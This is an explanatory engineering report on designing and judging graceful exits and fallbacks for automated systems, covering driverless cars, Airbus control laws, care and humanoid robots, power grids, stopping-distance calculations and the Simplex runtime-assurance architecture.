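# Graceful exit from automated operation: designing and judging a safe fallback for situations nobody anticipated

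## What a graceful exit is and how it differs from disengaging

A graceful exit ends automated operation with the hazard under control, either because the system has reached a safe state or because it has passed control to someone able to take it. Disengagement is only the moment when automated control stops, whatever happens next. Engineers have to plan exits wherever a lapse in control could hurt people, as in cars, aircraft, robots and trading systems. The difficult exits are those for situations nobody anticipated, because no engineer can have written a specific response to them.

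A driverless car is travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) on a motorway when its sensors pick up something across the road ahead that the software cannot interpret. It might be spray, a loose tarpaulin or a trailer on its side. Every camera, processor and brake is working.

If the software releases the controls, the car continues at nearly 30 metres per second with nobody steering, which makes the hazard worse.

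The car could brake in its lane. Braking reduces the energy of any collision with whatever lies ahead, over a distance that depends on speed, grip and reaction time. But it also leaves the car stationary in a lane where traffic is arriving at 30 metres per second. This may still be the best choice if the object is a trailer, but if it is spray, stopping creates a danger that didn't exist before.

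Or it could keep driving until it reaches a hard shoulder or an emergency bay, and stop there with its hazard lights on. This option has the best outcome of the three but is also the most demanding, because the car has to keep sensing, steering and braking for perhaps a minute on a road that its software has just failed to interpret.

### The terms

Engineers do not all use the terms for these outcomes in the same way. This report uses the definitions below.

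| Term | Meaning | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Graceful degradation | Losing capability in planned steps while the functions that protect people keep working | A building on its emergency generator runs fewer lifts and dims the corridors, but the exit signs stay lit |
| Fail-safe | Built so that a failure leads directly to a safe state | A lift brake that clamps when the power goes |
| Fail-operational | Able to keep performing the safety-critical function after a failure, at least until the system reaches a safe state | A hospital ventilator that switches to its battery |
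| Safe state | A state in which the system poses no unreasonable risk | An iron that is off and cold |
| Operating domain | The conditions that the designers built the system for (in driving, the "operational design domain") | For a robot mower, a dry lawn inside its boundary wire |
| Fallback | The response, by a person or the system, when normal automated operation cannot continue | A police officer directing traffic at a junction where the signals are dark |
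| Graceful exit | Ending automated operation with the hazard under control | A babysitter who falls ill, rings the parents and stays until one of them is home |

A babysitter who simply walks out has disengaged.

Writers use the "fail-" terms most loosely. *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues, 2026) sorts a car's fallbacks by the state they leave it in. A fail-safe response brings the car promptly to a controlled standstill, a fail-degraded one keeps it going within tighter limits (pulling over to the shoulder, for example), and a fail-operational one keeps full performance through duplicate equipment. Braking to a stop in a motorway lane would count as fail-safe, yet the paper lists a fallback that can only stop in lane as an example of "partial or uncertain" capability. Whether a fail-safe response is safe depends on where the car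 stops, so somebody has to check it for that place.

A safe state is not always available, either. McDermid (1980), in *An Overview of Reliable Computer System Design*, compared a nuclear reactor with an air traffic control system. If the reactor's computer develops a fault, operators can shut the reactor down, and normally must, because there is probably too little time to repair the fault before something worse happens. Nobody can quickly bring aircraft in flight to a safe state, so the air traffic control computer has to keep working, with reduced functions if necessary.

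BSI (2023), the British standards body, defines fallback as the process that delivers the full driving task once the automation has stopped operating. It lists four occasions for fallback: a mechanical breakdown, a failure of the automation, departure from the operating domain, and a driver who does not respond to a request to take over. A car can leave its operating domain with every component working, for example when it drives into fog.

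According to FAME's *Dynamic driving task fallback* (2024), an entry in an EU-funded glossary, the standard engineering classification of driving automation, SAE J3016, treats driving and fallback as distinct functions, and a system that can perform one can't necessarily perform the other. The entry gives the example of a Level 3 car, which drives itself within its domain but needs a person ready to take over. Such a car might be able to pull onto an empty shoulder where there is one, but have no fallback where there isn't. This ability doesn't raise the car to Level 4, because it works in only some of the circumstances that require a fallback.

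### From broken parts to unforeseen situations

The idea of graceful degradation comes from computing, at a time when the problem was nearly always a failed part. Anderson, Hoffman and colleagues (1962), in *D825*, described a computer that the American firm Burroughs had built for military command and control. Their main requirement was that it always be available. They rejected a single computer, because one failed part would disable everything, and a master computer with subordinates, because losing the master would do the same. They chose a design with up to four identical processors that shared one memory and could each run the operating system. When a module failed, the rest kept working, perhaps more slowly.

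Burroughs (1965) used the phrase itself three years later, in a briefing on another military computer, offering extra processors for "more throughput and/or graceful degradation". This use is early but not necessarily the first. The computing-dictionary entry for *fail-soft* still links graceful degradation to reduced service after "a single fault".

By 1972 the procedure for surviving a fault was well worked out. *A Study of Fault-Tolerant Computing* (Neumann, Goldberg and colleagues, 1972) broke it into steps: detect the error, stop it spreading, locate the fault, replace the faulty unit, and roll the system back to an earlier good state. In real-time control, these steps might take 10 to 100 milliseconds in total. The study also recorded two embarrassing outages in systems built for fault tolerance, where people had made a hardware problem worse. One lasted ten hours at a telephone exchange,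 and the other lasted 29 minutes in a New York Stock Exchange system.

Every step in that procedure requires something the motorway car lacks. There is no faulty unit to locate, and a spare computer running the same software would handle the object no better. No one can roll the car back to where it was two seconds ago, either. Neumann and colleagues themselves noted that rollback is harder in an unknown environment.

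Software pushed the field towards the problem of unanticipated faults. A program does not wear out, so when it goes wrong, circumstances have exposed a mistake that was there from the start. *System Structure for Software Fault Tolerance* (Randell, 1978; first published in 1975) proposed a way of structuring programs to cope with occasional hardware malfunctions and with "residual design inadequacies", meaning design mistakes that survive testing. The book chapter *Software fault tolerance* notes that most work on fault tolerance has dealt with anticipated faults, for which a designer can build in a remedy, whereas design faults are by definition unanticipated.

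Parhami (1988), in *From Defects to Failures*, used a car's brakes to trace how a hidden weakness turns into harm. A weak joint in the brake pipe is a defect. When the joint gives way, the system is faulty, and when the fluid runs low, its state is erroneous. It malfunctions when the driver presses the pedal and too little pressure results. The driver notices that the brake is degraded, and the brake has failed if the car does not stop when it must. There are several chances to intervene before failure, such as when a warning light shows that the fluid is low. An unforeseen object on a motorway leaves far fewer chances, because no component reading drifts out of range before the crash.

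Two of Parhami's remarks matter more for exits than the sequence does. The first is that a system can be working and have failed at the same time, since failure means not delivering what people expected of it. The second is that "fault tolerance" means nothing until someone specifies which faults the system must tolerate. Designers cannot list unforeseen situations, so the practical solution is to specify where the car must end up when something goes wrong, whatever the cause.

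Car makers now use one standard, ISO 26262, for malfunctions and another, ISO 21448, for hazards from a function that Shinde and colleagues call "correct but inadequate". The motorway car falls under ISO 21448.

### What a judge has to ask

Disengaging means that the controller stops operating the system, but whether an exit is graceful depends on the situation it leaves behind. A controller that disengages while the car is rolling towards a wall has not made a graceful exit. To exit gracefully, the controller may need to keep working for another minute before it disengages.

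So a log showing when the software stopped issuing commands is of very little use in judging an exit. Whoever judges it has to find out what state resulted, who or what was maintaining it, whether there was time to reach it, and whether the people affected knew.

The resulting state includes the surroundings, so "stopped" is not a full description of it. A car stopped just past a blind bend is in more danger than one stopped in an emergency bay.

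Some states remain stable without a controller, such as a car parked on level ground with the brake on. A moving car, a drone in the air and a half-completed set of trades all need one. If the state needs a controller, whoever judges the exit has to identify a person or a backup that was able to take control. Naming the driver as responsible in the owner's manual does not make the driver able to do so, for reasons related to human takeover.

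On time, Shinde and colleagues offer the most exact treatment. They define *transferability* as a vehicle's capability to pass from its main driving function to a fallback, and set two conditions on a valid transfer. It must add no new hazard. It must also finish within the fault-tolerant time interval, which is the time between a fault and the harm it could cause if nothing intervened. They then grade the capability from T0, a seamless transfer, through T1 (reliable but degraded) and T2 (conditional) to T3, no achievable fallback. The grade that engineers claim from the design can differ from the grade that the evidence supports in a given place, and the gap is

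ΔT = T(achievable) − T(designed).

Because T3 is the worst grade, a positive gap means the car falls short of its design. Suppose its makers claim T1 because it can pull over to the shoulder, but on one stretch of road the shoulder is blocked and the car can only stop in its lane. If the evidence there supports no better than T2, the gap is 1, and the makers have to qualify the claim, test further or keep the car off that stretch. At a gap of 2 or more, Shinde and colleagues treat the claim as invalid for those conditions unless the design or the operating domain changes.

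This is a useful discipline, but it doesn't fully fit unforeseen situations. Each claim refers to a declared family of faults, and the clock starts when a fault occurs. If nothing has broken, a judge would have to start the clock when the situation became dangerous, which may be well before the software detected anything unusual.

Whether people knew what was happening matters for everyone nearby as well as for the passengers. A driver following the car needs to see that it is stopping while there is still room to react. Shinde and colleagues call this *predictability*, the extent to which other road users can anticipate what a vehicle will do before they must commit to a response. An abrupt stop can protect the car's passengers and still be very hard for other road users to anticipate.

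### The 2022 Autopilot finding

Disengaging can be very different from exiting gracefully. *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (8 June 2022), from the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), deals with Tesla cars that struck emergency or road-maintenance vehicles while using Autopilot. Autopilot is a Level 2 system, which steers and controls speed but must be supervised by the driver at all times. Across sixteen such crashes, the agency found that on average Autopilot "aborted vehicle control less than one second prior to the first impact".

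The cars' other protections were also late. Forward collision warnings sounded immediately before impact in most of the crashes, and automatic emergency braking came on in about half. In crashes with video, a driver could have seen the scene for an average of 8 seconds before impact. In the eleven crashes with detailed vehicle data, all the drivers had their hands on the wheel, but none took evasive action between 5 and 2 seconds before impact. Four of those cars had given no visual or audible reminder to pay attention during the last period of Autopilot use.

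The figure is an average, but The Drive's *Tesla Autopilot Crashed Much More Than Other Driver-Assist Systems* reported it as if control had ended within the last second in each of the sixteen crashes. NHTSA did not publish the individual times, and one or two releases could have come earlier. For example, fifteen releases at half a second before impact and one at five seconds would average about 0.8 seconds.

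The finding also doesn't show why the system gave up control, and NHTSA gave no cause. A driver turning the wheel sharply at the last moment could have ended Autopilot's steering, as could some limit in the software, and the average would be the same. The US reporting rules would have defeated any attempt to keep a crash off the system's record by giving up control just before impact, since, as The Drive notes, they cover any crash in which such a system was active within the 30 seconds before impact. But the rules date from June 2021, after most of the sixteen crashes, and they don't show how the software worked.

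The finding does support a judgement about how Autopilot's control ended. When Autopilot stopped controlling the car, it was typically still closing on a stationary vehicle. The driver was meant to take over but, on the evidence, had not reacted, and now had less than a second on average. Tesla could fairly answer that a Level 2 system does not include an exit of its own, because the driver is the fallback throughout. That is correct as a classification, but it also means that the safety of the exit depended entirely on the driver's attention, which was the next subject of the investigation.

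NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) closed the technical analysis after a review of 956 crashes in which Autopilot was initially alleged to have been in use. For 109 frontal collisions the agency could measure how long the hazard had been visible, and in 59 of them it was five seconds or more. NHTSA's *EA22002 Close Resume* blamed a mismatch: Autopilot would operate in a wide range of conditions, while its means of keeping drivers attentive were weak. The agency counted at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse by drivers played an apparent part. By then Tesla had filed a recall, in December 2023, to strengthen the controls. (The agency also writes of "driver disengagement", by which it means inattention and not the automation letting go.)

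In 55 of the crashes in the 2024 analysis, NHTSA found that the driver appeared to have switched off the automatic steering by turning the wheel, possibly without realising it. The speed control stayed on, so the car kept its speed with nobody steering. In 43 of these cases, the crash came less than five seconds later. Rival systems that the agency tested suspended lane centring while the driver steered, then resumed it automatically.

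## Choosing the state the system should end in

Designers decide in advance what state a system should reach if it cannot continue, so that a car, for example, does not hold its speed while nobody steers. They have to decide separately for each phase of operation, because the right state can change from one second to the next.

For example, before each take-off the pilots work out a decision speed. If an engine fails below that speed, they brake and stop on the runway. If it fails above that speed, they no longer have room to stop, so they take off on the remaining power and come back to land.

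A designer can choose the end state for each phase of operation by asking what would happen if the controller stopped working. If the result would be stable and harmless, "off" is a good end state. For the other phases, the designer has to choose a different end state and list what must keep working until the system reaches it.

| System and phase | If the controller goes dead | State to aim for | What must work until then |
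|---|---|---|---|
| Train approaching a signal | The signal turns red | Train stopped at the signal | The train's brakes, and the driver |
| Airliner on take-off, below decision speed | It keeps accelerating | Stopped on the runway | Brakes and steering |
| Airliner in cruise | It flies on uncontrolled | Landed at a suitable airport | Flight controls, power, navigation |
| Care robot with empty arms | The arms stop or sink | Stopped, power off | Joint brakes |
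| Care robot with a patient half lifted | It may drop the patient | Patient back on the bed | Grip, arms, balance, force sensing |
| Power grid short of generation | A general blackout | Fewer customers supplied, grid stable | Generators, switchgear, control room |

The items in the last column are the expensive ones, because each has to keep working despite whatever went wrong. The care robot appears twice because its end state depends on what it is holding. Software that has made only half of a set of linked changes has much the same problem as a robot that has half lifted a patient.

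### When "off" is safe and when it isn't

Railway signals are the classic case of a safe "off". In the traditional design, a small current runs through the rails and holds a relay closed. A train's wheels divert the current, the relay drops open under its own weight, and the signal behind the train turns red. A cut cable or a dead power supply has the same effect. This kind of design is attractive for unanticipated situations because the engineer doesn't need to have foreseen the particular fault.

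Having a failed signal turn red works on railways because a stopped train stays where it is and the signals behind it hold back the next one. A car that stops in a motorway lane has no such protection, so its designers have to consider where it should stop. Even on the railway, a signal that fails to red makes trains queue, and staff may have to authorise drivers to pass it slowly.

An aircraft in cruise has no equivalent of a red signal. Its end state is on the ground at an airport that may be hours away, and it has to keep flying until it gets there. McDermid described the same difficulty for air traffic control.

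According to the survey *Physical AI* (2026), cutting a robot's power may release a load or destabilise the robot, and freezing a legged robot in mid-stride may make it fall. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) therefore defines a humanoid's safe state as standing still and balanced, with the motors still working. This means control software has to carry out an emergency stop. *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (2026) adds that whether a stop succeeds may depend on the robot's posture, and trains a monitor to predict the outcome.

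How a robot stops matters a great deal when it is holding a patient. In machine-safety standards, a Category 0 stop cuts the power at once, a Category 1 stop brings the machine to rest under power and then cuts the power, and a Category 2 stop brings it to rest and leaves the power on. *ARC-2* (2026) proposes that a care robot first continue its current action to a safe intermediate point, such as returning the patient to a supported position. The robot then requests a qualified operator, and makes a Category 1 or 2 stop if the handover doesn't happen in time.

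The proposal also allows an immediate Category 0 stop, whatever the robot is doing, if it breaches a hard safety limit. When the robot is holding a patient, this stop is safe only if the joints lock and the grip holds without power. A designer who adopted the sequence would have to check both conditions for each lifting posture.

Turning off a power grid would defeat its purpose, and restarting it is slow because many power stations need outside electricity to start. When generation falls short, operators and automatic relays disconnect some customers to keep the rest supplied, so the designer of this fallback has to decide who loses power.

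Mushkani (2025), in *Right-to-Override for Critical Urban Control Systems*, simulated a day of electricity shortage under two controllers, both of which left 76.5 megawatt-hours of demand unserved. Customers with medical or accessibility needs bore 49.7 megawatt-hours of that shortfall under the cost-minimising controller, compared with 14.2 under a fallback that capped this group's share and reserved certain supply lines. The data are synthetic, so the figures can't be used to predict results in a real city, but they show that two fallbacks can lose the same amount of service and do very different amounts of harm.

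### Three families of answer and their costs

Designers can have the system stop, continue with reduced capability, or continue at full capability using redundant parts. These options correspond to Shinde and colleagues' fail-safe, fail-degraded and fail-operational responses.

Stopping needs the least equipment. If a spring applies the brake and electricity holds it off, the brake will work after almost any electrical fault. The drawbacks are lost service and any danger that the stopped system creates for others.

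Continuing in full requires duplicates of everything the function depends on, including power supplies and wiring, and a way to decide which copy to trust when they disagree. This adds weight, expense and testing. It protects well against broken parts, but identical copies help little in an unforeseen situation, just as a spare computer would do little for the motorway car. Designers can reduce this weakness by using different sensors or independently written software, at further expense.

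Continuing with reduced capability is a compromise whose main drawback is complexity. Zarrouki, Klös and colleagues (2019), in *Fault-Tolerance by Graceful Degradation for Car Platoons*, worked out an example for platoons, in which cars follow each other closely to save fuel. They assumed that shutting a vehicle down on a motorway is unacceptable. Each car normally uses radio messages from the leader and from the car in front. If it loses the leader's messages, it relies on the car in front or asks that car to forward them. If it loses the messages from both cars, it uses its own distance sensors. When no acceptable mode remains, it leaves the platoon, stops as far to the right as possible and warns other road users.

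What the car gives up at each step is closeness. It keeps a gap of

gap = x + t·v,

where x is the distance to keep at standstill, t is the reaction time and v is the speed. Every failure adds a fixed amount to t, because the car now learns later, or less exactly, that the one ahead is braking. At 25 metres per second, for example, an extra 0.2 seconds means another 5 metres of gap. The car stays safe by giving up some of the fuel saving that was the reason for the platoon.

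The choice between stopping and continuing also determines how much hardware a vehicle needs. Ferreira and Fallahi (2026), in *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture*, modelled a hypothetical Level 4 car, meaning one that handles its own fallback within its operating domain. It had eight sensors and ten other components for computing, communication, power, steering and braking. In their model, a capability such as detecting objects is only as good as the weakest layer of equipment that it depends on. After a fault, each capability that the car still needs must satisfy

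min(φ₁, φ₂, …) ≥ Θ,

where each φ is the share of its original performance that a layer still delivers, and Θ is the minimum for the job that remains. To keep driving in a degraded mode, the car needed 0.70 of its original perception and 0.90 of its control. To carry out only a minimal risk manoeuvre, the driving actions that bring it to a stop, it needed 0.50 and 0.80. The functions that manage the fallback itself had to stay at 1.00 in both cases.

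The original design met these overall requirements. But when Ferreira and Fallahi checked the front, rear and sides of the car separately, the design fell short in six cases. The worst was a radar failure in fog, when the car couldn't judge well enough how fast things ahead were closing. The same hardware passed when the car was required to stop after a camera, lidar or radar failure instead of driving on.

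This makes stopping look cheap, and the best redesign in the model cut lifetime cost by about 5.5%. However, the model leaves out the costs of towing, recovery and fleet downtime, which would rise if cars stopped more often. All its inputs are also invented for the demonstration. Ferreira and Fallahi still argue convincingly that nobody can judge whether a spare sensor is necessary without knowing what the car must do after a fault.

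### The Airbus ladder

Airbus's fly-by-wire airliners, beginning with the A320 in 1988, have one of the best-known degradation ladders in service. The pilot's sidestick sends commands to computers, which move the control surfaces according to one of three main sets of rules, called control laws. The details vary by model, and the table describes the A320.

| Law | What the stick commands | Protections | What the pilot must do |
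|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | How hard the aircraft pitches, measured in g, and how fast it rolls; the computers trim automatically | Limits on g, nose-up and nose-down attitude, bank, angle of attack and speed | Fly and monitor |
| Alternate | Pitch as before; roll commands go directly to the surfaces | The g limit stays, but the attitude and bank limits go. Gentler corrections, which the pilot can override, replace the firm limits on angle of attack and speed; after some failures these go too | Keep speed, attitude and bank within limits, and act on any stall warning |
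| Direct | Surfaces move in proportion to the stick | None, though stall and overspeed warnings still sound | All of that, plus trim by hand and avoid large movements at high speed |

The angle of attack is the angle at which the wing meets the air. If it grows too large, the wing stalls and loses much of its lift. In normal law, pulling the stick fully back raises the angle only to a safe limit set by the computers, whereas in alternate law the same pull can stall the aircraft.

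A single failure usually leaves the aircraft in normal law. It generally drops to alternate law only after a combination of failures, such as the loss of two of the three units that supply air data. Further failures can put it in direct law, but on the A320 this also happens when the crew lowers the landing gear while in alternate law. The pilots therefore have to start trimming by hand on the approach, when they are already busy. If direct law is lost too, a mechanical backup lets the crew control the aircraft with the trim wheel and rudder pedals while they try to restore the computers.

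The aircraft can fly and manoeuvre in all three laws, but each step down removes some protection against pilots' mistakes and so demands more of the pilots. It makes sense to give up these protections first because they rely on sensor data and can endanger the aircraft when that data is wrong. In November 2014, two angle-of-attack sensors froze on a Lufthansa A321 climbing out of Bilbao. The computers, still in normal law, wrongly detected an approaching stall and pushed the nose down, and the aircraft lost about 4,000 feet. The crew regained normal handling by switching off air-data equipment, which put the aircraft into alternate law, the safer state in that situation.

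The ladder of control laws also suits failures whose causes nobody listed. The computers change law according to which data and equipment still appear reliable, without having to identify the cause, whether it is ice, a wiring fault or something less familiar. They do have to detect that the data are bad, however, and on the A321 two sensors that froze in similar positions outvoted the healthy one.

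### Ladders for robots

Several papers from 2026 propose ladders for robots, but these are untested. Most are sequences of actions that end with the robot standing still and a person in charge, whereas the Airbus laws describe conditions that an aircraft can fly in until it lands.

Eide and Holt (2026), in *ARC*, set out a five-step ladder in which the robot secures anything it is holding, announces its status, withdraws to a safe position, notifies the person responsible, and waits. The sequence is compulsory, so a problem that resolves itself by luck still counts against the robot's record. In their example, a robot would need at least 400 supervised hours, no more than 0.25 interventions per 100 hours (one in 400 hours), and at least 98% on their measure of following the ladder to earn more autonomy. Eide and Holt acknowledge that nobody has validated these thresholds empirically, and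 their paper has not been peer reviewed.

Securing the object first makes sense for a robot carrying a tray, but it is less clear what "withdraw" should mean for a robot supporting a person's weight. Eide and Holt partly avoid this problem by requiring live supervision for any task involving physical assistance, so that someone is already watching when the fallback ladder starts.

*Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) gives a different order. When no acceptable action remains, the robot stops, backs up to the last point where it had options, searches again for a plan, and finally asks for a person to operate it remotely. Stopping comes first because the framework assumes a certified braking manoeuvre that is safe from every state in the operating envelope. That may well be true for a wheeled robot in a warehouse, but it isn't for a humanoid in mid-stride, so designers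 can't simply apply the same order to both.

Designers can test any of these ladders against a requirement from *Physical AI* that each response remain feasible without the parts that have failed. A robot that has lost its grip sensor may not be able to secure the object, and one that has lost its network connection can't notify anyone. To run the test, they can go down the ladder once for each important component and cross out the steps that depend on it. If no steps are left, the ladder has no response to that component's failure.

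### A delivery van with a monitor

In *Improving Safety of Autonomous Vehicles*, Aniculaesei, Aslam and colleagues (2025) put a ladder of this general kind on a real automated parcel van, building an onboard monitor backed by a remote operator.

The monitor calculates a safe zone around the van from its speed and steering, and counts the laser-scanner points that fall inside. If the count exceeds a set number, the monitor treats the zone as blocked. It also measures the sharpness of the camera image, which drops when leaves cover the lens or the light is poor. Neither check requires the software to recognise the obstacle, which is an advantage when the object is unfamiliar.

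The van has four main modes: full autonomous driving, limited autonomous driving, remote manual driving and emergency stop. The monitor triggers only the emergency stop. The operator looks at the live sensor data and chooses any less drastic response. If a bin narrows the road, the operator can select the limited mode, and the van tries again with a smaller safety distance. If a person is playing with a ball in the road, the operator waits until they have gone and then restores full autonomy. If leaves cover the camera, the operator asks someone nearby to clean it.

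In the limited mode, the van has less clearance than usual, and the operator's supervision has to make up the difference. Most reduced modes instead add margin, as the platoon cars do when they drop back. Whether the exchange is good depends on how quickly the operator can see a problem and stop the van, which the study did not measure.

The team tested the system on a model car at one-eighth scale and then on a full-sized electric vehicle at a test track in Brunswick, Germany. The bigger vehicle handled differently, so they had to recalculate the safe zone. They also had to filter out false laser points that sunlight contributed to. After these adjustments, the monitor detected a static object and requested an emergency stop in drives at 5 to 20 metres per second. It also requested one when the team put a translucent bag over the camera.

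These demonstrations show that the parts work together. Aniculaesei and colleagues call the evaluation qualitative and give no figures for success rates, false alarms or stopping distances. They report that the system requested the stop "1 m before impact", which would have been too late to prevent a collision at any of the tested speeds. Even braking hard, at 8 metres per second squared, a car needs about 1.6 metres to stop from 5 metres per second and 25 metres from 20 metres per second. Perhaps they meant that the vehicle stopped with a metre to spare.

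They also designed the mode-switching logic so that software can check it exhaustively, and they argue that such a check shows the vehicle is always in one of the defined modes. The guarantee assumes negligible delay in the sensors and the radio link. It covers only the switching logic, not whether an emergency stop is safe on a particular street. They propose later letting the van request the limited mode without stopping first, and adding a monitor that measures how novel a situation is.

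### How degradation goes wrong

A reduced mode is dangerous if the people relying on the system don't realise it is active. In Airbus's alternate law, pitch control feels much as it does in normal law until the aircraft approaches a limit that the system no longer enforces. The cockpit displays show a message that protections are lost, and amber crosses replace the green marks for the attitude limits, but a crew dealing with many other warnings may not take this in. Air France 447 was in alternate law when it stalled over the Atlantic in 2009. The Tesla drivers who turned off automatic steering while the speed control stayed on were also in a reduced mode, possibly without knowing it.

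*A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements* (2026) lists alerting the operator among the things a degraded robot must do when a transfer of control fails. An alert that only names the mode is of limited use. To understand "alternate law", a pilot has to remember the table of protections, but any pilot would understand "you can now stall". *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of robot safety, argues that a degraded mode needs an explicit boundary on what the system can still do, and shouldn't count as normal operation with slightly worse performance. Designers could state that boundary in the alert.

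Modes can also become too numerous to test. The platoon design covers six basic failures, one each for two distance sensors, two motion sensors and two radio links. Each failure can be present or absent, which gives 2⁶ = 64 combinations, and ten failures would give 1,024. These counts ignore the order of the failures and what the car is doing when they occur.

Zarrouki and colleagues kept this manageable by handling communication, distance and motion separately and adding up the delays. The method saves work, but it assumes that failures don't make each other worse, and in one case they do. A car that has lost its radio links needs exact distance readings, so losing the laser scanner as well adds more to its reaction time than it otherwise would, and the designers had to add a special case. They found this interaction by analysis, but if they missed another, the car would keep too short a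 gap while still reporting an orderly degraded mode. They tested selected failures in simulation and assumed that the car detects every fault reliably and quickly.

Designers can give a system fewer fallback modes, so that several combinations of failures lead to the same simple one. Engineers can then test that mode thoroughly, but the system loses some capability it could have kept. This seems the better choice for unforeseen situations, because a larger set of finely graded modes would be based on the failures its designers thought of.

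A temporary mode can also become the normal one. Suppose the delivery van reaches the same narrow street every morning, and each time the operator selects the limited mode as an exception. Each decision is reasonable, but after a few months the van routinely drives on that street with a reduced safety distance.

Aviation deals with this by setting deadlines. An airline's minimum equipment list states which items can be out of order when an aircraft departs, and most of these items have a repair limit, commonly 3, 10 or 120 days. Mushkani proposes similar limits for automated city systems. Duty engineers could hold a system in its fallback for up to four hours, a municipal controller for up to 72 hours, and a civic board for up to 30 days, with a review in each case. The fault may still be there when the deadline expires, so the designer has to specify what happens then. Returning automatically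 to full operation would be the worst choice.

*Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* calls for developers to report how often a robot reaches each step of its ladder alongside how often it collides, because a robot that stays safe only by constantly stopping is not useful. The same count would draw attention to the van's narrow street. If one location accounts for most of the limited driving, the company can redesign the route, or test the smaller clearance properly and make it part of the operating domain.

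## Keeping a safe state within reach

A fallback only helps if the system can still carry it out. Suppose a car comes over a crest too fast to stop within the distance its sensors can see. Nothing has broken and the road may well be empty, but if a trailer is lying just out of view, the car can no longer avoid it. Designers therefore have to restrict what a system does in normal operation so that an exit is still available if something goes wrong. Airlines do this by planning routes that stay near diversion airports.

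### The stopping-distance test

If the fallback is to brake in the lane, the restriction is a limit on speed. A car travelling at speed v covers a distance vt during the delay t before its brakes take effect, and then v²/(2a) while it slows at a steady rate a. It can stop within a clear distance d only if

vt + v²/(2a) ≤ d.

The motorway car, at 30 metres per second with a delay of 0.5 seconds and braking of 4 metres per second squared, travels 15 metres before it starts to slow and another 112.5 metres while braking, a total of 127.5 metres. If its sensors can confirm only 100 metres of clear road, it can't stop in time. Even if it reacts as soon as an obstacle comes into view, it will hit the obstacle at nearly 15 metres per second (53 km/h). To stop within 100 metres, it must already be travelling below about 26.4 metres per second (95 km/h).

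The table changes one value at a time from this starting point.

| Conditions | Distance needed to stop from 30 m/s | Highest speed that still allows a stop |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s delay, 4 m/s² braking, 100 m clear | 127.5 m | 26.4 m/s |
| Delay of 1 s | 142.5 m | 24.6 m/s |
| Braking of 3 m/s² | 165 m | 23.0 m/s |
| 60 m clear | 127.5 m | 20.0 m/s |

The permitted speed falls more when the car loses a quarter of its braking than when the delay doubles. This is awkward because engineers can measure the delay in advance, but braking depends on the grip of a road surface the car hasn't reached yet.

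The formula also covers only what is ahead, so a car that passes this test may still be in danger from the traffic behind.

### The recoverable region

Control engineers apply the same reasoning to other machines. They first separate states that are acceptable now from states the system can recover from. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving toward it at 100 miles per hour. The car hasn't hit anything, so it still satisfies the rule against collisions, but no controller can prevent a crash.

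The recoverable region R is the set of states from which the backup controller can reach a safe state without passing through an unsafe one, whichever of the assumed disturbances occurs. In symbols,

R = { x : for every w in W, φ(s; x, w) ∈ A for all 0 ≤ s ≤ T, and φ(T; x, w) ∈ B }.

Here x is the system's present state, such as a car's position and speed. W is the set of disturbances the designers assumed, such as gusts of wind or slippery patches. φ(s; x, w) is the state the system reaches s seconds after the backup takes over, if disturbance w occurs. A contains every state that breaks no safety limit. B contains the safe states in which the backup can hold the system indefinitely, and T is the time allowed for reaching B.

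B doesn't have to mean standing still. Hobbs and colleagues mention circling patterns for fixed-wing aircraft and safe orbits for spacecraft.

The region depends on the backup controller as well as on the machine. If engineers replace hard emergency braking with a gentler stop, the region shrinks. It also shrinks as they add disturbances to W. If W included total brake failure, a moving car that relies on its brakes would have no recoverable states.

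Engineers can calculate the region in advance, so the system only has to look up whether it is inside. For complicated machines, however, the calculation may be intractable or may leave out many recoverable states. Alternatively, the system can simulate the backup manoeuvre repeatedly during operation. This copes better with changing surroundings, but the prediction becomes less reliable the further ahead it runs. In practice, engineers combine the two methods by establishing a small set B beforehand and having the system keep checking that it can reach B.

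### The Simplex architecture

The best-known way to keep a system inside its recoverable region is the Simplex architecture, developed by the computer scientist Lui Sha. According to Crenshaw (2008), Sha's 2001 article "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity" describes how to combine two algorithms so that the system has the safety of one and the features of the other.

Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the principle with a sorting task. A programmer has a fast sorting program that nobody can verify and a slow one that is provably correct. The system lets the fast program rearrange the items but not add, delete or change any. It then checks that the result is in order, which is easy. If the result is wrong or late, the system uses the slow program instead, so the final list is correct however bad the fast program is.

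A physical system often can't tell whether a command is correct, but it can predict where the command would lead. In each control cycle, Simplex works as follows:

1. The main controller proposes a command. This controller can be a neural network, a person or anything else, and the design doesn't rely on it for safety.
2. A decision module predicts the state that the command would produce.
3. If that state is inside the recoverable region, with some margin to spare, the module lets the command through.
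4. If not, the module rejects the command and the backup controller takes over.

When the module switches to the backup, the system is still in the recoverable region, because the module accepted the previous command only after checking that it led there. The backup can therefore still reach a safe state. If the module waited until the system had left the region, the backup might not be able to reach one.

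The module therefore has to act before the system reaches the edge. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes a common way to set the margin from the fastest rate at which the state can change and the length of a control cycle. At 30 metres per second, with ten checks a second, the motorway car covers 3 metres between checks. If it is also accelerating at 2 metres per second squared, its stopping distance grows by about 1.6 metres in that time. The module has to intervene while the car still has at least 4.6 metres more clear road than it needs to stop.

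The decision module rejects any command that would put the car in a position from which it couldn't stop safely. Like the Airbus control laws, it doesn't have to identify the cause of the problem, whether the main controller has mistaken a trailer for a bridge or has a programming error.

Sha's real-world example is the Boeing 777. Its normal flight-control software was new and complex, while its secondary controller used control laws from the Boeing 747, which had been in service for over 25 years. Sha argues that the normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that the secondary one can handle. As a result, the normal controller sometimes can't use its full ability.

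Sha also says engineers must verify that faults in the main controller cannot corrupt the backup, that the backup runs on time, and that it works correctly despite every fault the designers have assumed. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the original Simplex design protects only against faults in the main controller, not against faults in the backup or the decision module.

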